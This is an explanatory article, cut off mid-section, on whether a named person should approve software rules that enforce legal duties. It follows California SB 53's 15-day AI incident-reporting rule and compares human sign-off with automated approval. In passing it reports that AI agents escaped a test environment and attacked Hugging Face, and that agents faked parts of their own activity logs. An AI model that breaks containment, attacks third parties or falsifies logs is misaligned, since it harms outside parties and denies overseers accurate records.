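# Human Sign-off on Automated Compliance Rules

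## How a legal duty becomes a rule that software enforces

Automated compliance is the use of software to carry out or enforce legal duties. A bank's payment system stops transfers to people on a sanctions list. A hospital's records system flags a doctor who opens the wrong patient's file, and a company's incident tracker counts down the days to a regulator's deadline. Each system follows a rule that somebody wrote by turning a sentence of law into something a machine can apply without human help. Lawyers and programmers used to do all of this translation. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft the rule, and other software can test it and switch it on.

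A *legal-weight rule* is a machine-enforced rule that encodes a legal duty or changes someone's legal position when applied. Its *activation* is the moment it starts to govern what a system does. Some people think activation should wait until a named person has approved the rule and taken responsibility for it. Others would let software approve most rules and send only the doubtful ones to a person, which is called *escalation*. A third group distrusts sign-off as a safeguard, because a person may sign without really examining the rule, and the signature may still make everyone feel safer.

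Following one rule from start to finish makes the disagreement easier to understand, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a good example because its central sentence looks easy to code. It applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering" it. Turning that sentence into a working deadline in a company's incident tracker involves eight stages: legal text, interpretation, structured rule, executable code, testing, activation, enforcement and audit record.

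### The text and its interpretation

A coder can make a mistake before interpreting the law at all, by working from a description of it instead of the statute's text. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute also counts serious injuries towards the 50. A rule based on the analysis would miss an accident that seriously injured sixty people and killed none.

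The statute defines "critical safety incident" twice, so a language model told to extract the definition could return either one. The second definition, in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, applies to whistleblower protections and is wider. It covers general-purpose models below the computing threshold, and it includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) even if the only result is damage to property. The reporting duty covers such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The statute can also change after a rule is finished. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had asked the state to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. If the legislature agrees, software will keep enforcing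 the old rule until someone replaces it.

Once the coder has the right text, they must specify what counts as a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require harm: a breach involving the model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured.

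Applying that last definition takes a lot of judgement, as a case soon showed. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the definition element by element. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task. The test was arguably not "designed to elicit" the behaviour, because it was not meant to involve an attack on a real company. To them, increased catastrophic risk seemed the hardest element to establish. A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco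 news outlet.

Arnold and Llerena complain that officials often cannot tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the information that a report would give them. The coder has a similar problem. A field named `is_critical_safety_incident` can hold only true or false, and no log contains the answer, so a person has to decide and enter the value.

### When the clock starts

The deadline looks more mechanical. In code it is one line:

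```
report_due = discovered_at + 15 days
```

The rule's result depends on what goes into `discovered_at`. SB 53's definitions section does not define "discovering", and the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no guidance on when the period begins. The coder must therefore choose between when a monitoring system first raised an alert and when a person confirmed that the alert was a critical safety incident. If the alert fires on 1 March, an analyst opens it on 4 March, and the incident team confirms it on 12 March, the first option starts the period on 1 March and the second starts it on 12 March.

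| Event treated as discovery | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| First automated alert | 1 March | 16 March |
| Analyst opens the alert | 4 March | 19 March |
| Incident team confirms | 12 March | 27 March |

A lawyer could argue for either the earliest or the latest date in the table. The legislature found that timely reporting keeps authorities promptly informed of emerging risks, which supports the early date. So does a provision that lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more, since this makes it easier to file early. The wording of the sentence supports the late date, because a developer must discover *the critical safety incident*, and an alert is only a sign that there may be one. The report must also explain why the incident qualifies, which a company can hardly do before anyone has looked into it.

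If the deadline runs only from confirmation, a company can postpone it by investigating slowly. If it runs from the first alert, a company may run out of time because nobody recognised the alert as serious, so its safest course is to report many false alarms. A court might choose a date between the two, such as when a competent team should have known. That would be sensible in law but hard to implement in software, because no system logs that date.

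If the Hugging Face breach had met the other conditions, a lawyer could have dated its discovery to May, July or August. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May, Mission Local reported. According to KQED, a public broadcaster, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI realised only some days later that its test was the source. Arnold and Llerena noted in July that public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their efforts. In late August, METR, a research nonprofit, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which bears directly on deception.

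California may still narrow the choice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, lists how to triage AI incident information among the design choices the state makes at the start of implementation. Until someone with authority decides what counts as discovery, a programmer who sets `discovered_at` to the alert's creation time is making a legal decision, quite possibly without noticing.

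### Structure, code and tests

Before writing code, the team usually sets the duty out as a structured rule: who owes it, what triggers it, what they must do, for whom, by when, and subject to which exceptions. Qualifications tend to drop out at this step. SB 53, for example, has a second deadline: a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which might be the police. The 24 hours run from discovery of the danger, which can come days after discovery of the incident, so the two deadlines need separate fields. The 15-day duty is also "subject to" the 24-hour one, so the coder has to decide whether an emergency call to the police replaces the report to the Office or is required in addition to it.

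Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section also has an exception after the deadlines, which someone who stops reading at the deadlines will miss. The Office may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow that document complies with California's duty by doing so.

*Beyond Checklists* (Bernabei, Bramante and colleagues) checks products against the EU's cybersecurity law using Catala, one of the programming languages designed for legal rules. A Catala programmer writes each piece of code beside the passage of law it implements, and expresses a provision as a default with ranked exceptions. If two unranked exceptions apply at once, the program halts with an error instead of picking one. Catala also forbids recursion, so every calculation ends. These guarantees would catch a contradiction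 in the SB 53 rule but not a wrong reading of "discovering", because each reading is internally consistent.

At this point, a language model can draft the rule. In *Compliance as a Trust Metric*, for example, Wu and Konstantinidis (2026) describe a system they built to compare hospital activity logs with rules drawn from HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They began with a sentence from a compliance document saying that a doctor may read a patient's health record only if that doctor is the patient's designated physician. They gave a language model this sentence, a list of the terms it could use, and a worked example. The model proposed a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, that marks a violation when someone with the role of doctor reads a patient's health record but is not that patient's doctor.

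A human expert then checked whether the logic matched the sentence, whether the terms matched the hospital's database, and whether the model had invented or misread anything. The expert confirmed the rule without changes, so the example shows where a correction would happen but not how often an expert would make one.

A stricter reader might have objected that the rule applies only to people with the role of doctor, so a billing clerk who opens the same record does not trigger it. The clerk would violate an illustrative hospital rule elsewhere in Wu and Konstantinidis's paper, which requires anyone who reads a health record to be the patient's doctor. Another of their rules limits what clerks may see, so the gap may be harmless in practice. A stricter reader might also have pointed out that a doctor covering a colleague's night shift would trigger the rule unless the database lists that doctor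 for the patient. The expert's three checks did not cover whether HIPAA forbids that read, because the starting sentence was already somebody's interpretation of HIPAA.

Wu and Konstantinidis's GDPR rules have a similar weakness. One rule attributes a violation to a patient's doctor when the patient's request for erasure has waited more than 30 days. The GDPR allows one month, with an extension of two more months for complex requests, and places the duty on the organisation that controls the data. Wu and Konstantinidis write that every rule went through the same expert process.

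Testing did not and could not expose any of this. Wu and Konstantinidis generated synthetic logs of 5,000 to 500,000 entries, planted violations in 5% of them, and reported that the system found every one. Because the planted violations were of the coded rules, the result shows that the software applies its rules accurately, but not whether they are the right rules. Testing would also miss a misreading of the SB 53 deadline. A programmer who believes that the clock starts at the first alert will write a test that expects 16 March, and the code will pass it.

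### Activation, enforcement and the record

Activating a rule is often a small technical step, such as merging a file or changing a setting. The incident tracker then computes deadlines by the new rule. The obvious failures are releasing the wrong version and editing the rule between approval and release. Organisations can guard against both. Bernabei and colleagues run their system on Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain open only to authorised members, whose policies can block new code until the appropriate organisations approve it. They also store a *hash* of each document, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document.

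During enforcement, the tracker opens a case, sets the due date and warns the lawyers, or perhaps files the report itself. A correct rule can still fail at this stage if the tracker lacks the facts it needs. For example, if the developer's monitoring raises no alert and the victim notices the attack first, `discovered_at` stays empty and the countdown doesn't start.

The audit record should let an outsider reconstruct which version of the rule ran, on what facts, with what result, and who had approved it. SB 53 gives developers a particular reason to keep a good one. The state's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from internal use of the model, but it need not include the date of *discovery*. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries that the Office must produce from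 January 2027 contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The developer's own record may therefore be the only evidence of whether it met its deadline. That record should also explain why the team chose one reading of "discovering" over another, which ordinary system logs leave out. The logs must be stored where the systems they describe cannot access them, as METR's finding about the faked entries shows.

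### What a check, a review, an approval and an attestation establish

People use "sign-off" loosely for several different acts, and much of the argument over it comes from running them together.

An *automated check* is a test that software runs and that returns a pass, a fail or a score. The software may be a compiler, a set of test cases, or a language model acting as judge. A pass shows that the rule has the property tested, such as having no unranked exceptions. A good score from a language model is weaker evidence. Bernabei and colleagues caution that such models are probabilistic and guarantee neither logical consistency nor factual accuracy.

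A *review* is a person's examination of a rule, whether or not it ends in a decision. A competent, attentive reviewer can establish that the rule fits the material they compared it with. Someone who compares the HIPAA rule only with the hospital's policy sentence does not learn whether the rule fits HIPAA itself.

*Approval*, or sign-off in the strict sense, is a decision by someone with authority that a rule may take effect. The company's general counsel can approve the SB 53 rule without reading any of it, even though an engineer who has reviewed it thoroughly may have no power to do so. A *named approver* is an identified natural person whose approval activates the rule, as opposed to a committee, department or piece of software.

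An *attestation* is a recorded statement by an identified person or body that something specific is true, for which others can hold them to account. "I have compared this rule with the reporting section of SB 53, and it starts the clock at the first alert" is a much better attestation than "Approved", because it makes a specific claim that could turn out to be false, and everyone would know who made it. It establishes only that the person made the claim, so separate evidence is needed to show that the claim is true.

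Human review can fail in two ways that look identical in the record. *Rubber-stamping* is approving a rule without the examination that approval implies, such as by never opening the file. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias may spend an hour on the file, see a tidy rule with sensible names, and never think of the billing clerk. More review time might therefore cure rubber-stamping but do little for automation bias.

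A cryptographic signature looks the same in both cases as it would after a careful review. To make one, the signer's software combines a secret key with the exact text of the rule, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If a single character of the rule changes, the check fails. In Hyperledger Fabric, each organisation issues certificates that tie keys to its members. The signature proves which key signed which text, and the certificate shows whose key it was meant to be. Neither proves that the owner was at the keyboard, because a script with access to the key could sign a thousand rules overnight. They also don't prove that anyone understood what `discovered_at` would mean on the day of an incident.

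### A rule, a case and a programme

What the person signs also matters. They might approve a rule for all future cases, such as counting the 15 days from the first alert, a single decision under that rule, such as a finding that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable, or a whole compliance programme. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and forbids them to make materially false statements about their compliance with it. An executive who vouches for that framework vouches for hundreds of rules and decisions at once, most of which other people made.

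Much of the evidence about human sign-off concerns cases and programmes, and it applies only partly to rules. Someone approving a rule has to imagine cases that have not happened yet, whereas someone deciding a case has concrete facts to look at. A mistake in a rule also repeats in every case it covers until somebody notices. An executive who signs off on a programme relies on reports from subordinates and may never see a rule. An experiment in which people accept a machine's bad advice about one patient therefore gives some reason to worry about people who approve machine-written rules, though the tasks differ enough that the error rate could be higher or lower. A finding that executives take more care when they must personally certify a company's accounts is even less relevant, and provides very little evidence about whether a lawyer shown five lines of Prolog would ask how the rule applies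 to a doctor on the night shift.

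## The case for a named approver before a rule takes effect

Somebody chooses when SB 53's 15-day period starts, whether or not the company asks for a signature. Supporters of a named approver want the approver to know they are making a legal choice and to have the power to refuse the rule.

### Choosing a reading is a decision

Kennedy's (2000) *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* is about contract law, but one of its premises also applies here: every legal rule represents a choice, which lawyers resolve "by balancing conflicting considerations". When to start SB 53's clock is such a choice, because an early start brings false alarms and a late one rewards slow investigation. The company can't determine which of these matters more by reading the word "discovering" more closely. A language model can set out the considerations, possibly better than the company's lawyers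 would, and recommend an answer. But if the company adopts the recommendation automatically, it takes a position on what it owes the state without anyone there having thought about it.

Das (2026), a strong advocate of machine enforcement, still leaves legal questions to people. *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* proposes software that would hold back an AI system's action, such as a payment or the opening of an industrial valve, until a protected checker had confirmed that the action met every applicable constraint. Legal questions, such as whether human oversight is sufficient, are outside the checker's scope, and a "responsible legal, regulatory, or organisational authority" has to answer them first. Inside a company, that authority has to be a person or group, which the company can choose in advance.

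Software cannot be the approver, because the approver must be able to explain the rule to a regulator, a court or an injured person, and face some consequence if the explanation is poor. A language model can produce an explanation, but nobody can fire the model or question it under oath, and an explanation it gives a year later may have little to do with how the rule came about.

SB 53 puts the reporting duty on the developer, whoever or whatever wrote the rule, so a signature isn't needed just to have someone to sue. But the company's liability doesn't guarantee that anyone inside it has considered the rule. An engineer may assume that a lawyer settled the meaning of "discovering", while the lawyer assumes that the engineers copied it from official guidance. An approver who has signed a statement about what the word means can hardly claim to have left the question to others.

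Requiring the signature before activation also means that a rule stays off until the people who want it persuade the lawyer to approve it. Otherwise, a lawyer who dislikes a rule has to stop a release that is already under way. She needn't be confrontational, since just asking what the tracker will do if a victim spots the attack first would reveal that `discovered_at` stays empty in that case.

Probably the best argument for requiring a signature is that it forces information upward. An engineer may know that the monitoring system covers only some of the company's models but, if nobody asks, have no routine reason to tell a senior lawyer. A lawyer who has to answer for the rule has a reason to ask, and the engineer may check beforehand in expectation of the question. Chief executives who certify company accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, often collect signed statements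 from their subordinates for the same purpose. The benefit depends on subordinates being willing to report bad news and on the signer having time to read it. A lawyer who is told only, in a one-page summary, that all tests passed won't learn about the gap in monitoring.

### Fuller on the purposes of formality

Courts and legislatures have long required signatures, seals and witnesses for certain transactions, despite long-standing complaints that these are empty ritual. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1941) gave the classic defence in *Consideration and Form*, arguing that a legal formality can serve as evidence, encourage caution, and channel people's intentions into a form that others recognise.

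The evidentiary function is to prove that a commitment exists and what it covers. Suppose a company receives an alert on 1 March, confirms an incident on 12 March and files its report on 25 March. It will be tempted to say that it had always taken "discovering" to mean confirmation. A record signed in January would rule this out if it defined discovery as the first alert. If it defined discovery as confirmation, it would show that the company hadn't invented the reading to excuse a late report. Ordinary version-control software, which logs every change to code, already provides part of this evidence. It can show that somebody set `discovered_at` to the alert's creation time on a particular day, but not that they understood this as an interpretation of a statute.

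Formalities serve what Fuller called a cautionary function by making people stop and think before they bind themselves. He admired the wax seal because melting wax and pressing a seal into it put people in a suitably serious frame of mind. He also recognised that a formality is less necessary when the situation already makes people careful, as buying a house usually does. Merging a file takes a second, and a rule that fixes a legal deadline can sit in the same queue as a change to a button's colour, so by Fuller's test software releases are a good place for a formality. But the seal worked partly because people seldom used it, and a lawyer who clicks "approve" forty times a day will give little thought to the fortieth click. Anyone who relies on sign-off to make people cautious therefore has to keep the number of signatures small.

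The channelling function is the least obvious of the three and the one that software performs best. When a form is recognised, people know exactly what to do if they want a legal effect, and everyone else can see whether they have done it. Fuller borrowed a comparison with the stamp on a coin, which saves people from weighing and testing the metal. If the incident tracker loads only rules with a valid signature, engineers and language models can draft any number of rules without anyone mistaking a draft for the company's position.

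Fuller was writing about contracts, and his argument applies less well to compliance rules. Kennedy describes private autonomy, roughly people's power to settle their own legal relations, as "first among equals" in Fuller's scheme. A party who signs a contract binds themselves, but someone who approves a compliance rule binds their colleagues and may affect patients, customers or the public, none of whom agreed to it. Fuller's account explains what a signature can accomplish, but not why this particular person should have the power to give it.

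### Two institutions that rely on signatures

US federal agencies already do not start an information system until someone has taken responsibility for it. Under security guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that person is the *authorizing official*, who has the authority to formally assume responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk to the agency, its assets and individuals.

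The official bases the decision on documents that other people have to produce. Assessors test the system's security controls and report what they find. The system's owner then prepares a "plan of action and milestones", which NIST says sets out specific corrective measures. Revision 2 of Special Publication 800-37, NIST's guide to the whole process, separates three steps that an earlier revision combined: responding to risk, making the authorisation decision and reporting that decision. The official may delegate much of the preparation to a representative but must personally make the decision and sign the document that records it.

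The corresponding NIST control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires the official to authorise the system before it begins operating and to accept the use of any controls it inherits from elsewhere. An approver of the SB 53 rule would do well to follow the second requirement too, because the rule gets its starting time from a monitoring system that other people run.

Under an older version of the control, in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, the official's job is to "explicitly accept the risk". The official doesn't have to claim that the system has no faults, which would be almost impossible to do honestly. That version also requires the official to be a federal employee, though contractors may build and test the system. Advocates of a named approver propose much the same division of labour between people and language models. The official is also expected to oversee the system's budget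 or be responsible for the work it supports. Such a person can pay for repairs, but also has an interest in getting the system running.

The process in NIST's *Special Publication 800-37 Revision 1* is available to organisations outside government for voluntary use, but New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies is mandatory. The rule originally required each company, under 23 NYCRR 500.17, to certify by 15 February that it had complied during the previous calendar year, and to keep material for the state to examine, according to a summary from the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA). A company that knew it had not complied could not truthfully make this certification.

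The state changed this in 2023. A company now either certifies that it materially complied during the previous year or acknowledges in writing that it did not. An acknowledgement must identify the sections the company failed to meet, describe the failures, and either give a timetable for fixing them or confirm that they are fixed. The company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign, and the company keeps the supporting records for five years. Big I New York's *Cybersecurity Regulation Deadlines*, a timeline from an insurance trade association, puts the annual filing between 1 January and 15 April.

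The second option makes refusal practical. A security officer who cannot honestly certify compliance can propose the acknowledgement instead, and the chief executive, who has to sign the same document, will hear why. Requiring both signatures also helps because the security officer usually knows where the weaknesses are and the chief executive controls the money to fix them.

New York's signatures, however, come too late to serve as approval of a rule. A faulty rule that a company activated on 2 January 2026 could run until 15 April 2027 before anyone had to certify compliance for 2026. NIST's official signs beforehand, and a manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity before selling a regulated product. New York and NIST both show that large organisations can require named signatures, but they provide little evidence that the signatures prevent mistakes, because neither offers a comparison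 with similar organisations that don't use them. Both arrangements also cover whole programmes and systems, not single rules.

### The Regulation Record draft

A recent proposal would attach the approval to the rule itself. In *Constitutional AI Protocol*, Sato (2026) wants companies to download certified legal rules as programmers download code packages. A compliance specialist writes each rule in a structured format, which Sato calls a Regulation Record, and includes a plain-language statement of the duty in at most 500 characters. A program then compiles the record into Cedar, an access-rule language developed by Amazon Web Services. Before an AI agent takes each step, a second program checks the compiled rule and permits or denies the step.

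Who may certify a record depends on the kind of rule, which Sato sorts into tiers.

| Tier | Kind of rule | Who may certify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0-A | Absolute universal prohibition, such as the one on genocide | The ATP Foundation |
| 0-B | Qualified prohibition based on a treaty | The ATP Foundation or a regulator |
| 1 | Law of a particular jurisdiction | A regulator, or a provider that a regulator has licensed |
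| 2 | An organisation's own policy | The organisation |
| 3 | Limit on resources, such as a computing budget | The developer or the organisation |

The SB 53 rule belongs in Tier 1, so California's Office of Emergency Services or a licensed provider would have to certify it, and the company's general counsel could not. This requirement is stricter than most versions of the named-approver position, which would accept an approver from inside the company. The company would also be waiting for an office that has so far given no guidance on when the 15 days begin. It could perhaps put its own reading of "discovering" into a Tier 2 policy and certify that.

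Certification identifies the publisher and includes a plain-language statement that the record is accurate. In the third version of the draft, Sato added an endorsement, which ties the record to a particular text of the law. Alongside the law, the provision and the version of the text, the record gives the endorsing authority, the time and scope of the endorsement, and a digitally signed claim. It also states the legal basis, for which Sato allows four values:

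- `statute_clear`: the text unambiguously supports the rule.
- `interpretive_ruling`: the rule rests on an official ruling, which the record must identify.
- `internal_conflict_resolution`: two provisions of one law conflict, and a higher authority has chosen between them.
- `cross_statute_coordination`: the rule combines two or more statutes.

Every authority involved must co-endorse a rule in the last category. Sato's example is a disaster plan that coordinates prefectural and municipal commanders, who act under different laws. The enforcement software must not activate such a rule until all the endorsements are present and valid, and must suspend it if any endorsement lapses. For other co-endorsed rules, the record can list the additional endorsers as advisory.

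Sato also tries to account for changes in the law. At least once every 24 hours, software must check an official source for amendments to the provision since the endorsement. If it finds one, it suspends the rule immediately, without waiting for a person to confirm the change, and escalates the matter to a designated human operator. Actions it has already authorised may finish. The rule returns to service when the proper authority endorses it again, or when a person overrides the suspension and the log records who did so and why. If neither happens within 30 days, the software must alert the operator and then deny all new actions under the rule. Where the jurisdiction publishes official interpretations that a machine can query, a new interpretation has the same effect as an amendment.

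If California amends SB 53's reporting section, a daily check of this kind would stop the tracker from enforcing the old text without anyone noticing. But suspension suits prohibitions better than duties. Stopping an agent from making payments under an outdated rule is cautious, whereas stopping it from filing incident reports may break the law, because the duty to report continues during the suspension. The report for an incident discovered on the first day of a suspension would be due on day 15, halfway through the 30 days that Sato allows, so somebody would have to track that deadline by hand.

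The test for amendments also suspends rules too easily. It flags any amendment whose publication date *or* effective date is later than the endorsement. Suppose the governor signs an amendment on 1 October that takes effect on 1 January. The software would suspend the rule in October, although the old text still applies, and a new endorsement in November would fail the same test. Only a human override would keep the correct rule running until January.

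### Gaps in the draft

Sato's draft is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not itself a standard. Internet-Drafts expire after six months, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as "work in progress". Sato, the sole author, marks the draft as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's page for an earlier version of his companion proposal lists that proposal as an individual draft with no intended status in the series where the IETF publishes its standards.

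Two of the sample records name real regulators as certifiers, but both are illustrations without real signatures. One shows the European Data Protection Board certifying a GDPR rule, and the other shows FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, certifying a rule on suspicious transactions. Sato labels the two Japanese samples as uncertified. None of the samples yet contains the endorsement fields he added in June.

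The draft's most important gap for the named-approver argument is that the endorser need not be a person. The record identifies an authority by a web-style address and a publisher by its cryptographic key, so a valid signature could come from an office where no particular person made the decision. Sato also states that Regulation Records contain no personal data, which is hard to reconcile with naming an approver in one. He does require the operator's identity and reasons for an override, so under the draft, people are more personally accountable for departing from the endorsement process than for following it.

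The signature also covers the record, not the compiled code. Sato requires that any two conforming compilers produce rules that give identical answers. But the condition they translate is mainly a sentence of ordinary language, with a code "hint" that the compiler may ignore. The developer reviews the compiled code only when debugging. A regulator could therefore sign an accurate record that compiles into an inaccurate rule.

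Sato also claims that actions taken under a valid endorsement "are shielded from retroactive liability". An engineering document cannot grant such protection, though a legislature could. Sato (2026) is more cautious in the companion proposal, *The Constitutional AI Protocol (CAP) for Agentic AI Systems*, where he points out that "a human principal can authorize fraud", so knowing who made a decision does not establish that it was lawful.

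### A signed record for the 15-day rule

The suspicious-transaction sample is the closest thing in the draft to a model for the SB 53 rule, and it shows why someone should read a record before signing it. Its plain-language statement requires a report once the evidence of a financial crime reaches the grade "probable". However, the filing deadline applies only after a transaction is denied, and the rule denies only transactions that are graded "evident" or involve a sanctioned party. For a "probable" transaction, the rule alerts a compliance officer and a lawyer but, read literally, sets no filing deadline. An approver who compared the statement with the deadline would have good reason to refuse to sign.

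The sample also sets a 720-hour deadline without specifying when it starts. Under the underlying US regulation, a bank's 30 days start when it first detects the relevant facts. Sato's format has a field for a deadline's length but no dedicated field for its starting point, which is the main thing the approver has to decide for SB 53.

A better record would keep Sato's fields and add others that identify the approver and what they decided. The following example and its signatory are fictional.

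```
FIELDS BASED ON SATO'S DRAFT
record_id             us_ca.sb53.incident_report
operative_clause      Report a critical safety incident to the
                      Office of Emergency Services within 15 days
                      of discovering it.
input                 discovered_at = time of first automated alert
deadline_hours        360
law and provisions    SB 53, reporting and definitions sections
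version_identifier    text in force on 1 October 2026
endorsed_at           5 October 2026
review_trigger        amendment, or guidance on "discovering"
certification_expiry  30 September 2027

FIELDS ADDED FOR A NAMED APPROVER
approver              Maria Ortega, General Counsel
source of authority   board resolution of 3 September 2026
basis                 unsettled text; approver's choice
readings rejected     analyst opens alert; incident team confirms
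reason                a report on time under this reading is also
                      on time under both of the others
known gap             no alert if an outsider notices first;
                      incident lead enters the date by hand
not covered           24-hour duty to disclose imminent danger
evidence              test results; legal memo; engineer's note on
                      which models the alerts cover
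code_hash             fingerprint of the compiled code
statement             "I have compared this rule with the sections
                      listed above. It starts the clock at the
                      first automated alert. I accept the known gap."
signature             covers every line above
```

The `basis` line needs a new value because none of Sato's four fits. The text is not clear, there is no ruling to cite, and the difficulty isn't a conflict between provisions or statutes. If Ortega had to choose from Sato's list, she would probably pick `statute_clear`, and the record would then hide the decision her signature is supposed to show.

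Both sections of the statute appear because an amendment to the definition of "critical safety incident" would change the rule without changing the text of the reporting section. A daily check of the reporting section alone would miss it. California would also need its own connection to Sato's system, since the US source in the draft is the federal code. The `code_hash` line ties the signature to the program that will run.

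To fill in the `known gap` line, Ortega has to ask the engineers, and they have to tell her about gaps they might otherwise not have mentioned. She can then refuse to sign until they fix a gap, or accept it openly, as NIST's official would. If the line is blank, an auditor can later ask whether there were no gaps or whether nobody looked.

Even this record can become misleading without anyone editing it. If an engineer raises the threshold at which the monitoring system issues an alert, the clock will start later in some incidents and never start in others, but the signature will still be valid. Ortega would have to list the alert threshold among the review triggers, and somebody would have to make sure she was told of any change to it.

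## The case for automated approval with people handling exceptions

A program could check every night whether anyone had changed the alert threshold behind Ortega's rule, so she wouldn't have to rely on an engineer to tell her. It could do the same for every other rule the company enforces, including ones nobody has looked at since they went live.

Supporters of automated approval would also let the program test each new or amended rule, activate those that pass, and escalate the rest to a person. A company with thousands of rules and one general counsel has to decide which rules she reads. Test results may be a better guide than the order in which they reach her, even if she understands the law better than the software does.

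### Speed, scale and change

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, predict that AI companies will eventually rely on algorithms instead of human overseers to comply with AI laws. Cost is part of their argument. They cite an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act can make up to 17% of an AI system's total expense, and a company that sells in several countries has several such laws to follow. But they think manual compliance would fail even if it cost nothing. AI systems routinely contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and developers change them so often that a system has probably changed by the time human assessors finish their work.

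Marino and Lane propose a pair of programs. The Inspector checks whether an AI system complies with the law and, if it doesn't, identifies the provision and the faulty part. The Mechanic then repairs the fault, perhaps by cleaning a dataset or retraining a model, and calls the Inspector again, until the system passes. Marino and Lane want the repaired system to go live automatically, because a person who has to test or deploy it, such as a named approver, "nibbles away" at the main benefit of fixing a violation quickly, perhaps before it harms anyone.

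*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a set of workshop slides, gives an example of a change that a one-off approval would miss. A company rebuilds the index from which its chatbot retrieves documents, and the chatbot's rate of made-up answers in one subject rises from 4% to 9%. The model's weights haven't changed, so the rebuild doesn't trigger a new assessment under the EU AI Act. An approval signed the week before would also remain valid, but a test that runs every night could detect the increase by the next morning.

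Automated tests are also more consistent than people. Two lawyers may read "discovering" differently, and the same lawyer may read it differently on different days. An ordinary software test gives the same result on the same rule every time. A language model acting as judge may not, but a company can run it on the same rule a hundred times and measure how much its answers vary, which would be impractical with a lawyer.

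Marino and Lane think it is worse for the Inspector to wrongly report compliance than to wrongly report a violation. If it wrongly reports a violation, the company makes an unnecessary repair, but if it wrongly reports compliance, nobody repairs anything, the harm continues, and the company may face penalties. Marino and Lane therefore want high *precision*, meaning that when the program reports compliance, it is nearly always right.

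Marino and Lane also concede that "gray areas" in the law, if they exist, would threaten the whole approach. One gray area is when SB 53's 15-day period starts. An Inspector can check whether the tracker starts the clock at the first alert, but only after somebody has decided that it should. Their proposal is a blueprint without a working Inspector or Mechanic, so evidence that automated approval works has to come from existing systems.

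### How SAGE chooses what people see

The most detailed example comes from *SAGE*, by Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) at Centific. Clients send Centific guidelines for data-annotation projects, in which workers label data by, for example, drawing boxes around objects in images. Managers used to spend two or three days turning each document into rules and instructions. SAGE does most of that work with language models and selects which of the resulting rules a person needs to see.

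A language model extracts the rules from a document and puts each into a fixed format with 26 fields. Ordinary code then checks each rule's structure, such as whether the required fields are present and contain permitted values. Almost all the rules (99.1%) passed these checks.

A language model acting as judge next gives each rule five scores from 1 to 5. The scores cover whether the rule is clear, whether it suits the people it addresses, whether it includes all conditions and edge cases, whether it is in the right category, and whether its severity rating matches the consequences of breaking it. The lowest score decides what happens:

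- If every score is 4 or 5, SAGE approves the rule.
- If the lowest score is 2 or 3, the rule goes to a person.
- If any score is 1, SAGE rejects the rule.

SAGE sends a rule to a person if even one score is low, because an average could hide that score. For example, a rule with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2 averages 4.4, but SAGE still sends it to a person. It also sends every rule that it inferred rather than found in the document, whatever the scores.

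Sedigin and colleagues ran SAGE on 120 documents. It processed 115 of them successfully and extracted 3,896 rules. They then measured how each added layer of checks affected the rules.

| | No checks | Tests and scoring added | Duplicate removal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 3,896 | 3,896 | 3,779 |
| Approved automatically | 3,896 | 2,782 | 2,698 |
| Sent to a person | 0 | 1,114 | 1,081 |

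With scoring in place, SAGE approved 71.4% of the rules, sent 28.6% to people and rejected none. Human review of one complex document took 23 to 31 minutes, while managers estimated that doing the whole job by hand would take 1,423 minutes. Sedigin and colleagues claim only that the saving is roughly tenfold or more.

SAGE also looks for gaps where the guidelines are ambiguous or missing something, and turns each into a question for a person. It found 1,040 gaps. For legal rules, this may be more useful than the scoring. A general counsel who is asked "Does discovery mean the first alert or the team's confirmation?" can make the key decision without reading any code. But she won't get the question if the model doesn't detect the ambiguity.

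### What the judge let through

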